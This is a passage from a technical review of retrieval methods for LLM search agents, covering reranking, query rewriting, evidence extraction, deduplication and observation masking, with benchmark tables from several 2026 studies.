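| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 0 | 40.4 | 100,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 20 | 54.0 | 240,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 50 | 58.0 | 690,000 |
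| gpt-oss-120b | High | 0 | 51.2 | 1,290,000 |

Sharifymoghaddam and Lin conclude that moderate reranking is often a better use of the budget than more reasoning. Their results at depth 20 support this, as medium effort with reranking beat high effort without it for both agents, at half the cost or less. For gpt-oss-20b, the saving depends on the price of cached text, falling from a half to about a sixth at $\alpha = 0.1$. At depth 50, medium effort with reranking made the same agent nearly eight points more accurate than high effort alone, but cost a third more.

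The reduction in effective tokens for gpt-oss-120b looks larger than it would normally be. At high effort, its runs reached the 128,000-token limit and the system began cutting old text. After that, the system could reuse only 2% of the input. If it had reused 95%, as it did for the smaller agent, high effort would have used about 470,000 effective tokens, still about twice as many as medium effort with 20 candidates.

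Sharifymoghaddam and Lin reduced computation further by replacing the listwise reranker with Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, a smaller, pointwise model that needs about a third as much computation per token as gpt-oss-20b. With 50 candidates, it raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to 44.7% at medium effort and 52.9% at high effort, compared with 49.1% and 56.0% for the listwise reranker. If each of the smaller reranker's tokens counts as 0.32 tokens, the medium-effort setup uses about 260,000 effective tokens, fewer than listwise reranking of 20 candidates, and achieves about the same accuracy.

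Running times for gpt-oss-120b, in seconds per question, follow a similar pattern:

| Effort | d = 0 | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| Medium | 9.0 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 60.0 |
| High | 184.7 | 175.8 | 168.3 | 150.7 |

These figures divide the total running time by the number of finished questions. Many questions ran in parallel, so each one took longer than this. At medium effort, reranking 20 candidates added about seven seconds, while raising the effort to high added 176. At high effort, reranking used more GPU time in total, even though its figure per question was lower, because the runs with a reranker used two GPUs and the runs without one used a single GPU.

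### The choice of reranker and the wording of the query

Meng and colleagues tested pointwise rerankers on the passage version of BrowseComp-Plus, with three retrievers. They used monoT5, the reasoning reranker Rank1, and RankLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores passages without writing reasoning. The agent was gpt-oss-20b at high effort, again with five results per search. The table shows accuracy in percent.

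| Retriever | No reranking | monoT5, d = 10 | monoT5, d = 20 | monoT5, d = 50 | RankLLaMA, d = 50 | Rank1, d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 67.8 | 68.7 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 41.7 | 47.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.4 |

The best setup, BM25 with monoT5 as the reranker at depth 50, raised accuracy from 57.2% to 68.9% and recall from 61.6% to 71.6%, and cut searches from 31.0 to 27.6 per question. The agent finished about 97% of the questions with or without the reranker, so the gain does not come from keeping runs from filling the context window.

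The same reranker also helped a second agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose accuracy rose from 44.5% to 58.6%. Reranking did not always reduce searching. With RankLLaMA at depth 10, GLM-4.7-Flash made 38.0 searches instead of 34.7, but its accuracy still rose by about six points.

The choice of retriever mattered more than the choice of reranker. At depth 50, the three rerankers scored within about two points of one another for every retriever, and their order varied by retriever. BM25 without reranking did about as well as the dense retriever with its best reranker. BM25 does well here partly because the passages are similar in length. On whole documents, its default settings favour long ones too much.

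Meng and colleagues point out that their best result is close to the 70.1% that GPT-5 scored in the original BrowseComp-Plus tests. GPT-5 read truncated documents from a dense retriever, without a reranker, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of good retrieval than of how the two models compare.

Rank1 did no better than the other rerankers, even though it writes out its reasoning, which makes it slow. In one failure, the agent's query `"section 4.1" radiation protein 2010` was meant to find a document containing all of these terms. Rank1 treated "radiation protein" as a single phrase and gave a score of 0.999 to an irrelevant passage about proteins that change after exposure to radiation. Meng and colleagues blame the training data, since Rank1 was trained on questions in ordinary language and agents write strings of keywords.

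That cannot be the whole explanation, because monoT5 and RankLLaMA were trained on the same questions. Perhaps a model that writes out an interpretation of the keywords is more likely to use a wrong one.

To reduce the mismatch, Meng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b rewrite each query as a question. Given only the query `"61,880" football attendance`, it produced "What is the football attendance number 61,880?" When it also had the agent's latest reasoning, it produced "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?", which is the question the agent was trying to answer.

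Questions written from the query alone barely changed accuracy. With the reasoning included, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 55.7% for SPLADE-v3 and from 41.7% to 45.9% for the dense retriever, but fell from 57.2% to 55.7% for BM25, which depends on exact words. Giving Rank1 the questions written with the reasoning, while SPLADE-v3 still searched on the original queries, raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% at depth 10. monoT5, a simpler reranker, had scored 59.9% in the same position with the original queries, so rewriting brought Rank1 level with it or slightly ahead. The results suggest the question form matters less than the information in the agent's reasoning.

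### Smaller gains on shorter tasks

Reranking helps less on HotpotQA. In *Dissecting Agentic RAG*, Shaikh (2026) removed one component at a time from a system built on Qwen2.5-7B and tested each version on the same 5,000 questions. The full system splits the question into sub-questions and retrieves 20 passages for each. A small cross-encoder picks the best five, and the model answers from everything collected.

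Removing the reranker from the full system lowered exact match from 53.2% to 51.5%, a small but statistically significant loss, and lowered F1 by 2.1 points. The reranker added almost nothing to the running time of 5.6 seconds per question.

Stopping after one retrieval lowered exact match much more, to 46.1%, and Shaikh concludes that the retrieval loop is the main source of the gains. But that version searches only for the first sub-question. Another version, which searches once with the whole question, scored 51.9%. Compared with that version, splitting the question and searching several times added 1.4 points, about as much as the reranker.

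A reranker might help more if it learned which passages lead to correct answers. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a training method for this called RRPO. It works as follows:

1. The reranker scores 100 passages from BM25, and the scores become probabilities.
2. The system draws one passage at a time. If three passages have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is drawn, the other two have chances of 0.6 and 0.4 in the next draw.
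3. After each draw, a fixed reader model answers from the passages chosen so far. The reward combines exact match, F1 and whether the correct answer appears in the response.
4. Training strengthens choices that earn more than the original reranker's top passages would have earned, and weakens those that earn less.

The original reranker serves as the standard of comparison because a separate model trained to predict the rewards worked poorly.

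On HotpotQA, with three passages for the reader, BM25 alone gave 24.2% exact match. GTE, an ordinary reranker, raised this to 28.2%, and RRPO training raised it to 30.0%. The trained reranker also helped readers not used in its training, including GPT-4o. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, with five passages, the scores were 26.1% for BM25, 26.9% for GTE and 27.7% after RRPO training. With three passages instead of five, training lowered exact match by 0.1 points. On MuSiQue, F1 with a single passage barely changed, going from 16.33 to 16.35.

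Wu and colleagues attribute the MuSiQue result to BM25, which retrieves too little of the evidence for these questions. The reranker's design may also contribute. It still scores each passage separately against the whole question, so training on answers cannot teach it how one passage links to the next.

Reranking can also make answers worse. In the same experiments, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B lowered exact match on HotpotQA from 24.2% to 17.0%, slightly below the reader's score with no passages. Yet it raised the score from 20.3% to 31.2% on AmbigNQ, a set of mostly one-hop questions, and it is the same small reranker that helped gpt-oss-20b so much on BrowseComp-Plus, perhaps because it handles an agent's narrow queries better than whole multi-hop questions. But the size of the loss on HotpotQA remains puzzling, because the same model slightly improved the ranking of HotpotQA passages in RE3RANK's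 tests, which also used whole questions.

### Rerankers and retrievers built for agents

Five relevant passages may still make a poor set if they all repeat the same fact. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, train a reranker to choose good sets. For each training query, GPT-5.1 writes a list of weighted criteria, or *rubric*. Some criteria apply to the whole set, such as covering every aspect of the query and avoiding repetition and contradictions. Others apply to single documents, such as coming from a reliable and current source.

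The reranker, RubricRanker, first learns to imitate selections that GPT-5.1 made when given the rubric. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward is the weighted average of its selection's rubric scores. For example, a selection that scores 0.8 on coverage (weight 5), 0.5 on repetition (weight 2) and 0.6 on reliability (weight 3) earns a reward of (4.0 + 1.0 + 1.8)/10 = 0.68. After training, RubricRanker makes its selections without being given a rubric.

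Liu and colleagues tested RubricRanker with an 8-billion-parameter agent on four sets of research questions, most of which call for long answers. Google supplied 30 candidates per search. The average score was 54.0 without reranking, 57.5 with the best existing reranker and 60.1 with RubricRanker. The largest gain was on WebWalkerQA, from 44.5 to 58.0, but some of the training questions came from a companion set to WebWalkerQA. Each test sample had only 100 or 200 questions.

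Giving the reranker more candidates improved performance only up to about 30 candidates on WebWalkerQA and about 40 on HotpotQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the context becomes too long for the reranker itself, since it reads all the candidates in one prompt.

In their single-retrieval tests, reranking with BGE-reranker-large also lowered exact match on Natural Questions, a one-hop dataset, from 31.0% to 28.0%, although it raised exact match on HotpotQA from 29.8% to 35.3%.

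Training can also improve the retriever itself. In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) take a query from the middle of a search, give the agent one of 20 candidate passages and let it continue to a final answer. Passages that lead to a correct answer rank above those that do not, and a language model's relevance score breaks ties. The retriever then learns to pick the top passage from the original question and the current query.

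With a 7-billion-parameter agent, Agentic-R improved exact match over E5, the retriever it started from, by 4.1 points on HotpotQA, 5.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.5 on MuSiQue. In a smaller version of the experiment, leaving out the final answers lowered the average score over seven test sets by 1.1 points, and leaving out the relevance scores lowered it by 1.7. A passage may therefore be useful to the agent mostly because it answers the current query.

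*AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's reasoning as part of the query. In one example, an agent searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary retriever returned pages about video game studios. The agent's reasoning just before the search showed that it was looking for a musician who had recorded a progressive house track in the back room of a small studio. AgentIR turns the reasoning and the query into a single vector, which takes no extra model call because the agent has already written the reasoning.

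To make training data for a retriever, Chen and colleagues ran an agent on questions with known answers and evidence. At each search, a language model with access to the correct answer reranked the retrieved documents together with the known evidence. The top document became the example to match, and the bottom seven became examples to avoid. In effect, the retriever learns during training to imitate a reranker that has the answer.

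The next table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus for three agents, in percent. Every row except the last starts from the same retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

| Retrieval | Tongyi DeepResearch | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 48.7 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Query only, top 20 reranked by Qwen3-8B | 55.7 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| Query and reasoning, no training | 55.5 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained, query only | 59.4 | 59.2 | 57.5 |
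| Trained, query and original question | 63.3 | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| Trained, query and latest reasoning (AgentIR) | 66.3 | 67.0 | 64.7 |
| Trained, query and recent history with documents | 60.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Agentic-R | 44.7 | 45.7 | 46.8 |

These results help show whether to search with the current query, the original question or both. After training, adding the original question to the query raised scores by three to four points, and adding the latest reasoning instead raised them by about seven. In the Lost Gravity example, reasoning such as "Mack Rides made the ride, so the next step is to find the company's country" adds the word "country" to the query without bringing up more articles about the ride.

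Adding the recent history, including the retrieved documents, barely improved on the query alone. Chen and colleagues think that irrelevant documents in the history lead to more irrelevant results. With Tongyi DeepResearch, 11% of the runs with this input found no evidence documents, and those runs averaged 37 searches, compared with 27 overall. The agent's latest reasoning works better as a summary of the history, probably because it repeats confirmed facts and drops most failed guesses. It would still pass on a mistake the agent has not noticed, such as mistaking Vekoma for the maker of Lost Gravity.

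Agentic-R did worse on this test than the untrained 4-billion-parameter retriever. Its training questions needed only about two hops, and it started from an older and smaller model. Including the original question in its input is not the problem, since the same input worked well in the version Chen and colleagues trained.

### Whether a better retriever makes reranking unnecessary

AgentIR beat reranking of the top 20 candidates by 9 to 14 points and needed fewer searches. Reranking more candidates would narrow the gap but probably not close it. For gpt-oss-120b, AgentIR scored 17.5 points above Qwen3-Embedding-8B, while reranking 50 candidates from Qwen3-Embedding-8B gained 12.2 points in Sharifymoghaddam and Lin's study. Training a retriever for agents therefore looks like a better choice than adding a general-purpose reranker.

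Combining a stronger retriever with a reranker could work better than using either alone. AgentIR's searches with gpt-oss-120b found 78% of the evidence, and some of the rest may rank just below the top five results, where a reranker could move it up. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, reranking the top 50 results with monoT5 still added 11.7 points with the strongest of three retrievers, compared with 14.2 points with the weakest.

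The RRPO experiments, however, show that on short questions, better queries can make an ordinary reranker nearly useless, though one trained for the reader model still helps. Wu and colleagues raised F1 on HotpotQA from 35.4 to 41.8 with Query2Doc, in which a language model writes a passage that might answer the question and adds it to the query. The ordinary GTE reranker added 5.8 points to plain BM25 but only 0.3 on top of Query2Doc, where the version trained with RRPO added 2.3.

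The difference between the two test sets may come from how much evidence the first five results leave out, since BrowseComp-Plus questions have about three times as many evidence documents as HotpotQA questions.

### Tests with stronger agents

Most of these experiments use open models with at most 120 billion parameters, partly because of cost. Running GPT-5.2 once on BrowseComp-Plus costs $1,000 to $2,000, according to Meng and colleagues. They ran it once, without reranking. It averaged 74 searches per question and reached the 100-step limit on 354 of the 830 questions. Those 354 counted as wrong, so its accuracy was only 45.1%, although its searches found 74.7% of the evidence.

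Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Question's Gambit*, tested GPT-5.5 with a method that reranks only the opening batch of results. Before the agent starts its own searches, the method goes through these steps:

1. The agent's model splits the question into clues, such as a date, a place or part of a title.
2. BM25 searches for each clue. A second model rewrites the clue using words from the documents found, and BM25 searches again with the clue, the rewritten version and the question together.
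3. A pointwise reranker scores all the documents found against the full question, and the agent receives the best ones.

The agent starts with better search results and then searches as usual. On BrowseComp-Plus, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 83.1% to 90.5%, and accuracy also rose for DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.4-mini.

It is unclear how much of the 7.4 points comes from reranking, because the method also changes the first queries and enlarges the pool of candidates. The method scores documents against the full question, so it can give a low rank to the document needed for the second hop in a question like the one about Lost Gravity. This is less of a problem for BrowseComp-Plus questions because they list many clues about the answer, and a document may match several of them without any linking fact.

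## Extracting and filtering each new batch of results

Reranking changes which results the agent reads but not how much it reads. Filtering shortens the results, either by dropping whole passages or by keeping only the sentences that seem useful. This saves space in the context and can remove distractors, but it can also delete evidence. Suppose an agent starts with the query "Where is Lost Gravity?" A filter that keeps only the answer would keep "Walibi Holland" and delete the name "Mack Rides" from the same article. The agent would see that name again only if a later search returned it and the filter kept it.

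### Old results or new ones

Xue and colleagues measured which parts of the context do the most harm. Their agents answered questions from three single-hop and four multi-hop test sets and could search any number of times, getting three passages per search. Each successive variant hid more of the earlier steps, but the agent always saw the question and the newest results. The table gives exact match for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

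| What the agent sees | Average, seven sets | MuSiQue | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 27.5 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| No earlier documents | 29.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| No earlier documents or queries | 30.4 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| No earlier documents, queries or reasoning | 30.3 | 10.6 | 2.7 |

Removing the earlier documents raised the average by about two points. The gain is slightly smaller than the table shows, because the seven baseline scores actually average 27.8. Most of the gain came from 2WikiMultiHopQA and from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Removing the earlier reasoning as well made the agent search more, probably because it repeated searches whose findings it could no longer see. The 3-billion-parameter model's average stayed between 24.3% and 25.2% throughout.

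With the older text removed, the agent still often failed when the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Xue and colleagues infer by elimination that the newest documents cause most of the harm. But this assumes that distracting text causes the remaining failures. A small model may also fail because it cannot combine two facts, or because it words the answer differently from the reference. The runs were also short, and many made only one search, which left no earlier documents to remove. Hiding old results has a larger effect when an agent makes 30 searches, because there is far more old text to distract it.

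A more direct test is to clean up the newest documents and see whether the answers improve.

### Extracting what answers the query

Xue and colleagues did this with a *context refiner*, a model that reads the query and the three passages and writes out only the information that bears on the query. They trained it in four steps:

1. GPT-4 answers training questions in the same search loop, extracting the important information after each search.
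2. The team discards every run that ends in a wrong answer.
3. Another model checks that each remaining extract follows from the passages and adds nothing to them.
4. A model of the same size as the agent learns to write these extracts from the query and the passages.

In one example, the agent has to name the director of the 1966 film *Lost Command*. The search also returns an article on *The Command*, an Iranian film from 2005, and without extraction the agent gives that film's director. Extraction cuts the results from 1,287 tokens to 143, leaving only the article on the right film, and the agent answers correctly.

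The next table compares the refiner with other ways of shortening the text, again with the 7-billion-parameter agent. Every column except the last shows exact match, in percent.

| Method | Average, seven sets | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Searches on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 27.5 | 24.6 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 30.5 | 29.8 | 25.0 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
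| Extraction by GPT-4 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 27.6 | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| Extraction by the agent's own model | 29.2 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Trained refiner | 32.2 | 32.0 | 27.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 |

The refiner came within a point of GPT-4 and raised the average by more than twice as much as removing the earlier documents did. This only partly supports the inference about the newest documents, because every batch is the newest when it arrives, so extraction also leaves less old text in the context later. The extracts also came from GPT-4 or a model trained to imitate it. Extraction by the agent's own model, without training, raised the average by only 1.7 points, slightly less than removing the earlier documents did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a stronger model process the passages first.

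Extraction by GPT-4 scored 2.7 points higher than summarising by GPT-4, and Xue and colleagues conclude that keeping the details relevant to the query works better than general summarising. However, the two methods were also applied to different text, since the summaries covered the previous context and the extracts covered only the latest passages.

An extract can also contain facts that were not in the passages. For example, one question is which Canadian singer appears on the album *Hndrxx*. The passages, as printed in the paper, list The Weeknd among the guests but don't give his nationality. The extract adds that he is Canadian, which is the fact the agent needed. This addition is correct, but a wrong one would look just as much like evidence. The check for added facts covered only the training data.

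Dropping passages by their retrieval score barely helped. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were 27.9% and 28.0%. Xue and colleagues point out that a cut-off can remove evidence along with the noise. These cut-offs may also have removed very little, since the retriever, E5, tends to score even poor matches well above 0.5.

They then built the refiner into reinforcement learning, so that the agent trained on extracts and its own reasoning instead of full passages. This agent averaged 36.6%, compared with 36.2% for a trained agent modelled on Search-o1. That gap is too small to mean much, and the full Search-o1 design also condenses documents, so the comparison may be between two kinds of refinement. An agent trained the same way on unrefined passages is a better control, and it averaged 34.6%. Refinement also reduced the agent's searches from 2.1 to 1.7 per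 question and the time per question from 17.7 to 16.9 seconds, including the time spent refining.

All these agents were trained on only part of the usual data. The original Search-R1 averaged 43.1% on the same seven sets without refinement, so it is unclear whether a fully trained agent would gain as much from it.

### Why MuSiQue did not improve

On MuSiQue, all four refinement methods scored below the unrefined baseline of 9.8%. The drops are small. The refiner scored 8.6%, which is about 29 fewer correct answers out of 2,417 and could be chance. Its failure to improve on the baseline is more surprising, because it gained seven points on HotpotQA and nine on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

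One possible reason is that an extract for the current query leaves out what later hops need, as with the query about Lost Gravity's location. MuSiQue has the longest chains of the four multi-hop sets, so this kind of loss has the most chances to occur there.

*Bridge Evidence* suggests that such losses could be common. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested each document that an agent had read in two ways. They gave it to a separate reader with the original question, and they deleted it to see how the search changed. They found that 35.7% of documents improved the search but not the reader's answer. For example, one question asks for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that names Linda Lingle without mentioning a party does not help the reader, but the agent needs her name for its next query.

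The 35.7% is probably too high, because it counts any improvement in the search, however small, and some of the differences will be noise. The share was 27.2% when Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used retrieval scores instead of the reader's judgement. The result is also more of a warning about filters that use the original question than about Xue and colleagues' refiner, which uses the current query. Its extract for "sixth governor of Hawaii" would keep Lingle's name.

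The second possible reason is that the agent stopped too early. Refinement cut its searches on MuSiQue from 3.1 per question to between 1.2 and 1.4, too few for questions that need two to four linked facts. An extract often reads like a finished answer, which may encourage the agent to stop. Several other results fit this explanation:

- Removing earlier documents left the number of searches on MuSiQue almost unchanged, at 2.9, and accuracy rose.
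- GPT-4's summaries did not depend on the current query, but they cut searches just as much and also failed to improve the score.
- The 3-billion-parameter agent made only 1.6 searches before refinement, so it had less searching to lose. Three of the four methods raised its score slightly, from 6.8% to between 7.2% and 7.5%.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, accuracy rose by nine points even as the refiner cut searches from 3.4 to 1.6. Many questions in that dataset name the two things they compare, so a single search may find most of the evidence. MuSiQue's design removes many such shortcuts.

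Early stopping therefore seems more likely to be the main cause, although both problems may contribute. Making the refined agent search three times on every MuSiQue question would help separate their effects, but Xue and colleagues did not try this.

### Filtering web pages with code

More text can be safely removed from web pages than from Wikipedia passages. *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports that about 20% of the text in an agent's search results was irrelevant material such as advertisements. Reranking and filtering the results raised accuracy by 3.5% with a Google search service.

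An agent can also write its own filter. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes a search tool that lets Claude write and run code on the results before they enter its context. For example, the code might search a long page for a name and return only the matching lines. The agent knows the question and everything it has found so far, so it can keep details that a filter working only from the current query would drop, but it must decide what to look for before reading the page.

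On BrowseComp, the tool raised accuracy from 33.3% to 46.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.3% to 61.6% for Opus 4.6. On DeepsearchQA, where each question has many correct answers, F1 rose by about seven points for both models. Across the two test sets, the models used 24% fewer input tokens on average. Writing the code also uses tokens, and Anthropic found that total token use, weighted by price, rose for Opus 4.6.

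These gains are much larger than those from reranking or filtering on the Wikipedia sets, and they come from stronger models on much harder questions. But running code may also help in other ways, such as comparing facts across pages, and the test does not separate those effects from that of a shorter context.

### Letting the agent choose how much to read

Another way to avoid losing evidence is to hide most of the text at first and show more on request. DeepControl, the system in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026), first shows each search result as a title and one sentence, and the agent can ask to expand any result into the full passage. The agent could skip the article on Condor after one sentence and open the one on Lost Gravity. If it chose wrongly, it could still open the other passages.

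The agent learns when to expand a result and when to stop searching through reinforcement learning, with help from a controller. The controller rates each batch of evidence $e$ by its *utility*:

$$U(e) = \rho \cdot \text{Novelty}(e) + (1 - \rho) \cdot \text{Effectiveness}(e)$$

Novelty is high when the evidence differs from what the agent already has, and effectiveness is high when the evidence helps answer the question. The weight $\rho$ balances the two. The controller guides the agent towards expanding the most useful passages. It tells the agent to stop after several searches of low utility. If the agent tries to stop while its searches are still useful and it is not yet confident of the correct answer, the controller tells it to search once more. The controller can judge this because it has the correct answer during training. Its messages become rarer as training goes on, and at test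 time the agent runs without it.

With Qwen2.5-7B, DeepControl averaged 47.9% exact match over the seven test sets. Xiong and colleagues report a gain of 9.4 points over Search-R1, but they are comparing it with the version trained from the same instruction-tuned model. The gain is 4.7 points over the stronger version, which was trained from the base model.

On the 3-billion-parameter model, the full system averaged 41.1%. Removing the control over how much to expand lowered the average to 36.4%, and removing the control over when to stop lowered it to 38.0%. Showing short results first did not help on its own. An agent that could expand results but was trained without the controller averaged 31.1%, slightly below Search-R1's 32.5%.

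Xiong and colleagues also report 30.3% for a version without any control, but this result may not come from a separate experiment. That version's scores on all seven sets are identical to published Search-R1 scores, five from one version of Search-R1 and two from the other.

Compared with that version, the controlled agent searched less on single-hop questions (1.6 times instead of 2.0) and more on HotpotQA (2.4 instead of 1.8). Removing its last search lowered exact match on HotpotQA from 40.2% to 29.4%, while forcing one extra search lowered it to 38.1%. Stopping one search too early therefore lowered this agent's score about five times as much as searching once too often, which makes it more plausible that early stopping limited the refined agents' performance on MuSiQue.

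### Removing repeated results

Successive searches often return some of the same passages. In *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed Search-R1 to replace any passage the agent had already read with the next-best unread one. The agent still read three passages per search, all of them new. They tested this on 500 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, using the 7-billion-parameter model without further training.

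Exact match rose from 46.4% to 47.8%, or seven more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Searches per question rose slightly, from 2.39 to 2.50. Sharma and colleagues had expected that if the agent was repeating searches because it had lost track of earlier passages and needed to see them again, accuracy would fall. It did not, so the repeats probably helped little, though they may not have done much harm either. In the DetouR experiments, Search-R1 rarely repeated a search when it used its own retriever, which leaves little for this method to fix.

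Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini extract useful facts after each search and add them to a running list. The extraction used the original question, so it might have missed the name Mack Rides, but the agent also saw the newest passages in full and could find the name there. This version scored 49.0% with 2.14 searches per question. Combining it with removing repeats gave 48.0%.

The 2.6-point gain amounts to 13 questions, and it came with an extra call to a stronger model after every search. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether Search-R1 could write the list itself.

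### Choosing training evidence to suit the reader

A selector can also take account of what the reader finds difficult. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, propose a method of this kind called BAR-RAG. Its selector picks five passages out of 25, and the reader then tries the question ten times. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the main part of the selector's reward is

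$$R = \min\left(\frac{\hat{p}}{0.5}, \frac{1 - \hat{p}}{0.5}\right)$$

The reward peaks at 1 when the reader succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.2 when the reader succeeds nine times out of ten, and to 0 when the reader always succeeds or always fails. The selector therefore learns to choose passages that make the question hard but possible to answer. For the Lost Gravity question, it might include the articles on Lost Gravity and Mack Rides, with the one on Condor between them.

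Such passages are useful for training the reader, but not for answering a user's question. The reader and the selector take turns training for up to three rounds. At test time, the system drops the selector and gives the reader the retriever's ordinary top five passages, so any improvement comes from the reader.

With Qwen2.5-7B and a single retrieval, training the reader helped much more than reranking did. Exact match on HotpotQA was 28.9% for the untrained reader, 28.1% with a reranker added, 32.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on retrieved passages and 38.8% after BAR-RAG. On MuSiQue, the scores were 4.7%, 5.5%, 6.8% and 9.1%, in the same order.

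The selector may not explain the improvement on multi-hop questions. When Sun and colleagues left it out and trained the reader by reinforcement learning on ordinary search results, the HotpotQA score rose to 41.9%. In the same comparison, the selector did improve scores on the two single-hop datasets, by 4.8 and 4.4 points.

Sun and colleagues also had the trained reader cite the passages it used, and then removed the others. Exact match on HotpotQA barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.5%, so filtering out the uncited passages would not help this reader. The test does not show that the reader is robust to distractors, because it would probably have cited any passage that led it to a wrong answer.

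### Training the reader to pick out evidence

RAG-RL trains the reader for this task directly. In *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a question with all its evidence passages and up to 18 distractors. The model had to answer the question and cite the supporting passages. It earned 5 points for a correct answer, plus 5 times the share of evidence passages it cited, and lost 2 points for each wrong citation. It also received a separate reward for following the output format. A model that answered "Germany" and cited the two evidence articles, Lost Gravity and Mack Rides, along with a distractor, Condor, would earn 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 points before the format reward.

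The team trained on about 5,000 questions from each dataset. They trained one version with the full set of distractors in every example, and another with the full set in half of the examples and at most one distractor in the other half. The table gives answer F1, in percent, with distractors and with the evidence alone.

| Training | HotpotQA, distractors | HotpotQA, evidence only | 2WikiMultiHopQA, distractors | 2WikiMultiHopQA, evidence only | MuSiQue, distractors | MuSiQue, evidence only |
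|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 67.9 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 25.9 | 41.2 |
| All hard | 66.0 | 74.3 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| Half easy, half hard | 68.9 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.1 | 47.2 | 65.1 |

Including easy examples helped on all three datasets, and the model sooner learned to cite correctly. The order of the examples made almost no difference. Shuffling them in a version with gradually increasing difficulty changed F1 on MuSiQue by only 0.4 points.

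Training raised the scores with distractors by 8 to 22 points, but it made the model harder to distract only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the loss from distractors shrank from 22 points to 4. The model may have learned from that dataset's templates which kinds of article usually hold the evidence. On MuSiQue, distractors lowered the untrained model's score by 15 points and the best trained model's by 18. On HotpotQA, they lowered scores by about seven points both before and after training. On these two datasets, training mostly made the model better at answering from whatever it was given.

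Much of that improvement came from learning the required output format. When Huang and colleagues rewarded the format but not the answers or citations, F1 on MuSiQue with distractors still rose from 25.9% to 41.3%, about 70% of the full gain. The untrained model's score therefore understates how well it could read the passages.

Every training example also included all the evidence, so the model never had to recognise that a document was missing, which a search agent must do. Huang and colleagues suggest training the model to reply that a question is unanswerable when the passages do not contain enough information.

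## Hiding or removing older search results

A system can let the agent read each batch of search results in full and remove the text later, whereas filtering requires a judgment about what matters before the agent has used the results. In the Lost Gravity example, the agent reads the articles on the ride, the park and Condor, then writes "Mack Rides made Lost Gravity" in its reasoning. It can then work from that sentence without the three articles, unless it misread them or later needs a detail it did not write down.

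### The masking rule

*Observation masking* replaces old observations with a short placeholder but keeps the model's own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed the signal-to-noise ratio for search results, tested it with nine models and three retrievers. When the agent is about to take step $t$, it sees the observation $o_i$ from an earlier step $i$ as

$$m(o_i) = \begin{cases} o_i & \text{if } i \ge t - 5 \text{ or } o_i \text{ contains an error} \\ \text{placeholder} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

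At step 8, for example, the agent sees the results of steps 3 to 7 in full. For steps 1 and 2, it sees only the placeholder, which gives the tool and its arguments, such as a search for "Lost Gravity roller coaster manufacturer", but not the results. Error messages stay because they help the agent correct a faulty call. In a check on 100 questions with a 4-billion-parameter model, masking the error messages as well raised the failure rate for opening pages from 18.6% to 22.6%.

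Masking keeps every page in a store outside the context, so the agent can reopen it. Unlike summarising, masking needs no extra model calls.

Each search returned 15 results, and the agent could also open pages and look for exact words in them. Runs could last up to 500 turns.

### Which agents gain

The next table lists the BrowseComp-Plus results in order of accuracy without masking. Recall is the share of gold documents found in the masked runs. The gain is in points, the extra tool calls are counted per question, and all other figures are percentages.

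| Model | Retriever | Recall | Unmasked | Masked | Gain | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | BM25 | 44 | 23.6 | 29.9 | +6.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | BM25 | 49 | 28.9 | 35.5 | +6.6 | 32.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | BM25 | 54 | 32.7 | 38.9 | +6.2 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 62 | 41.9 | 47.7 | +5.8 | 29.7 |
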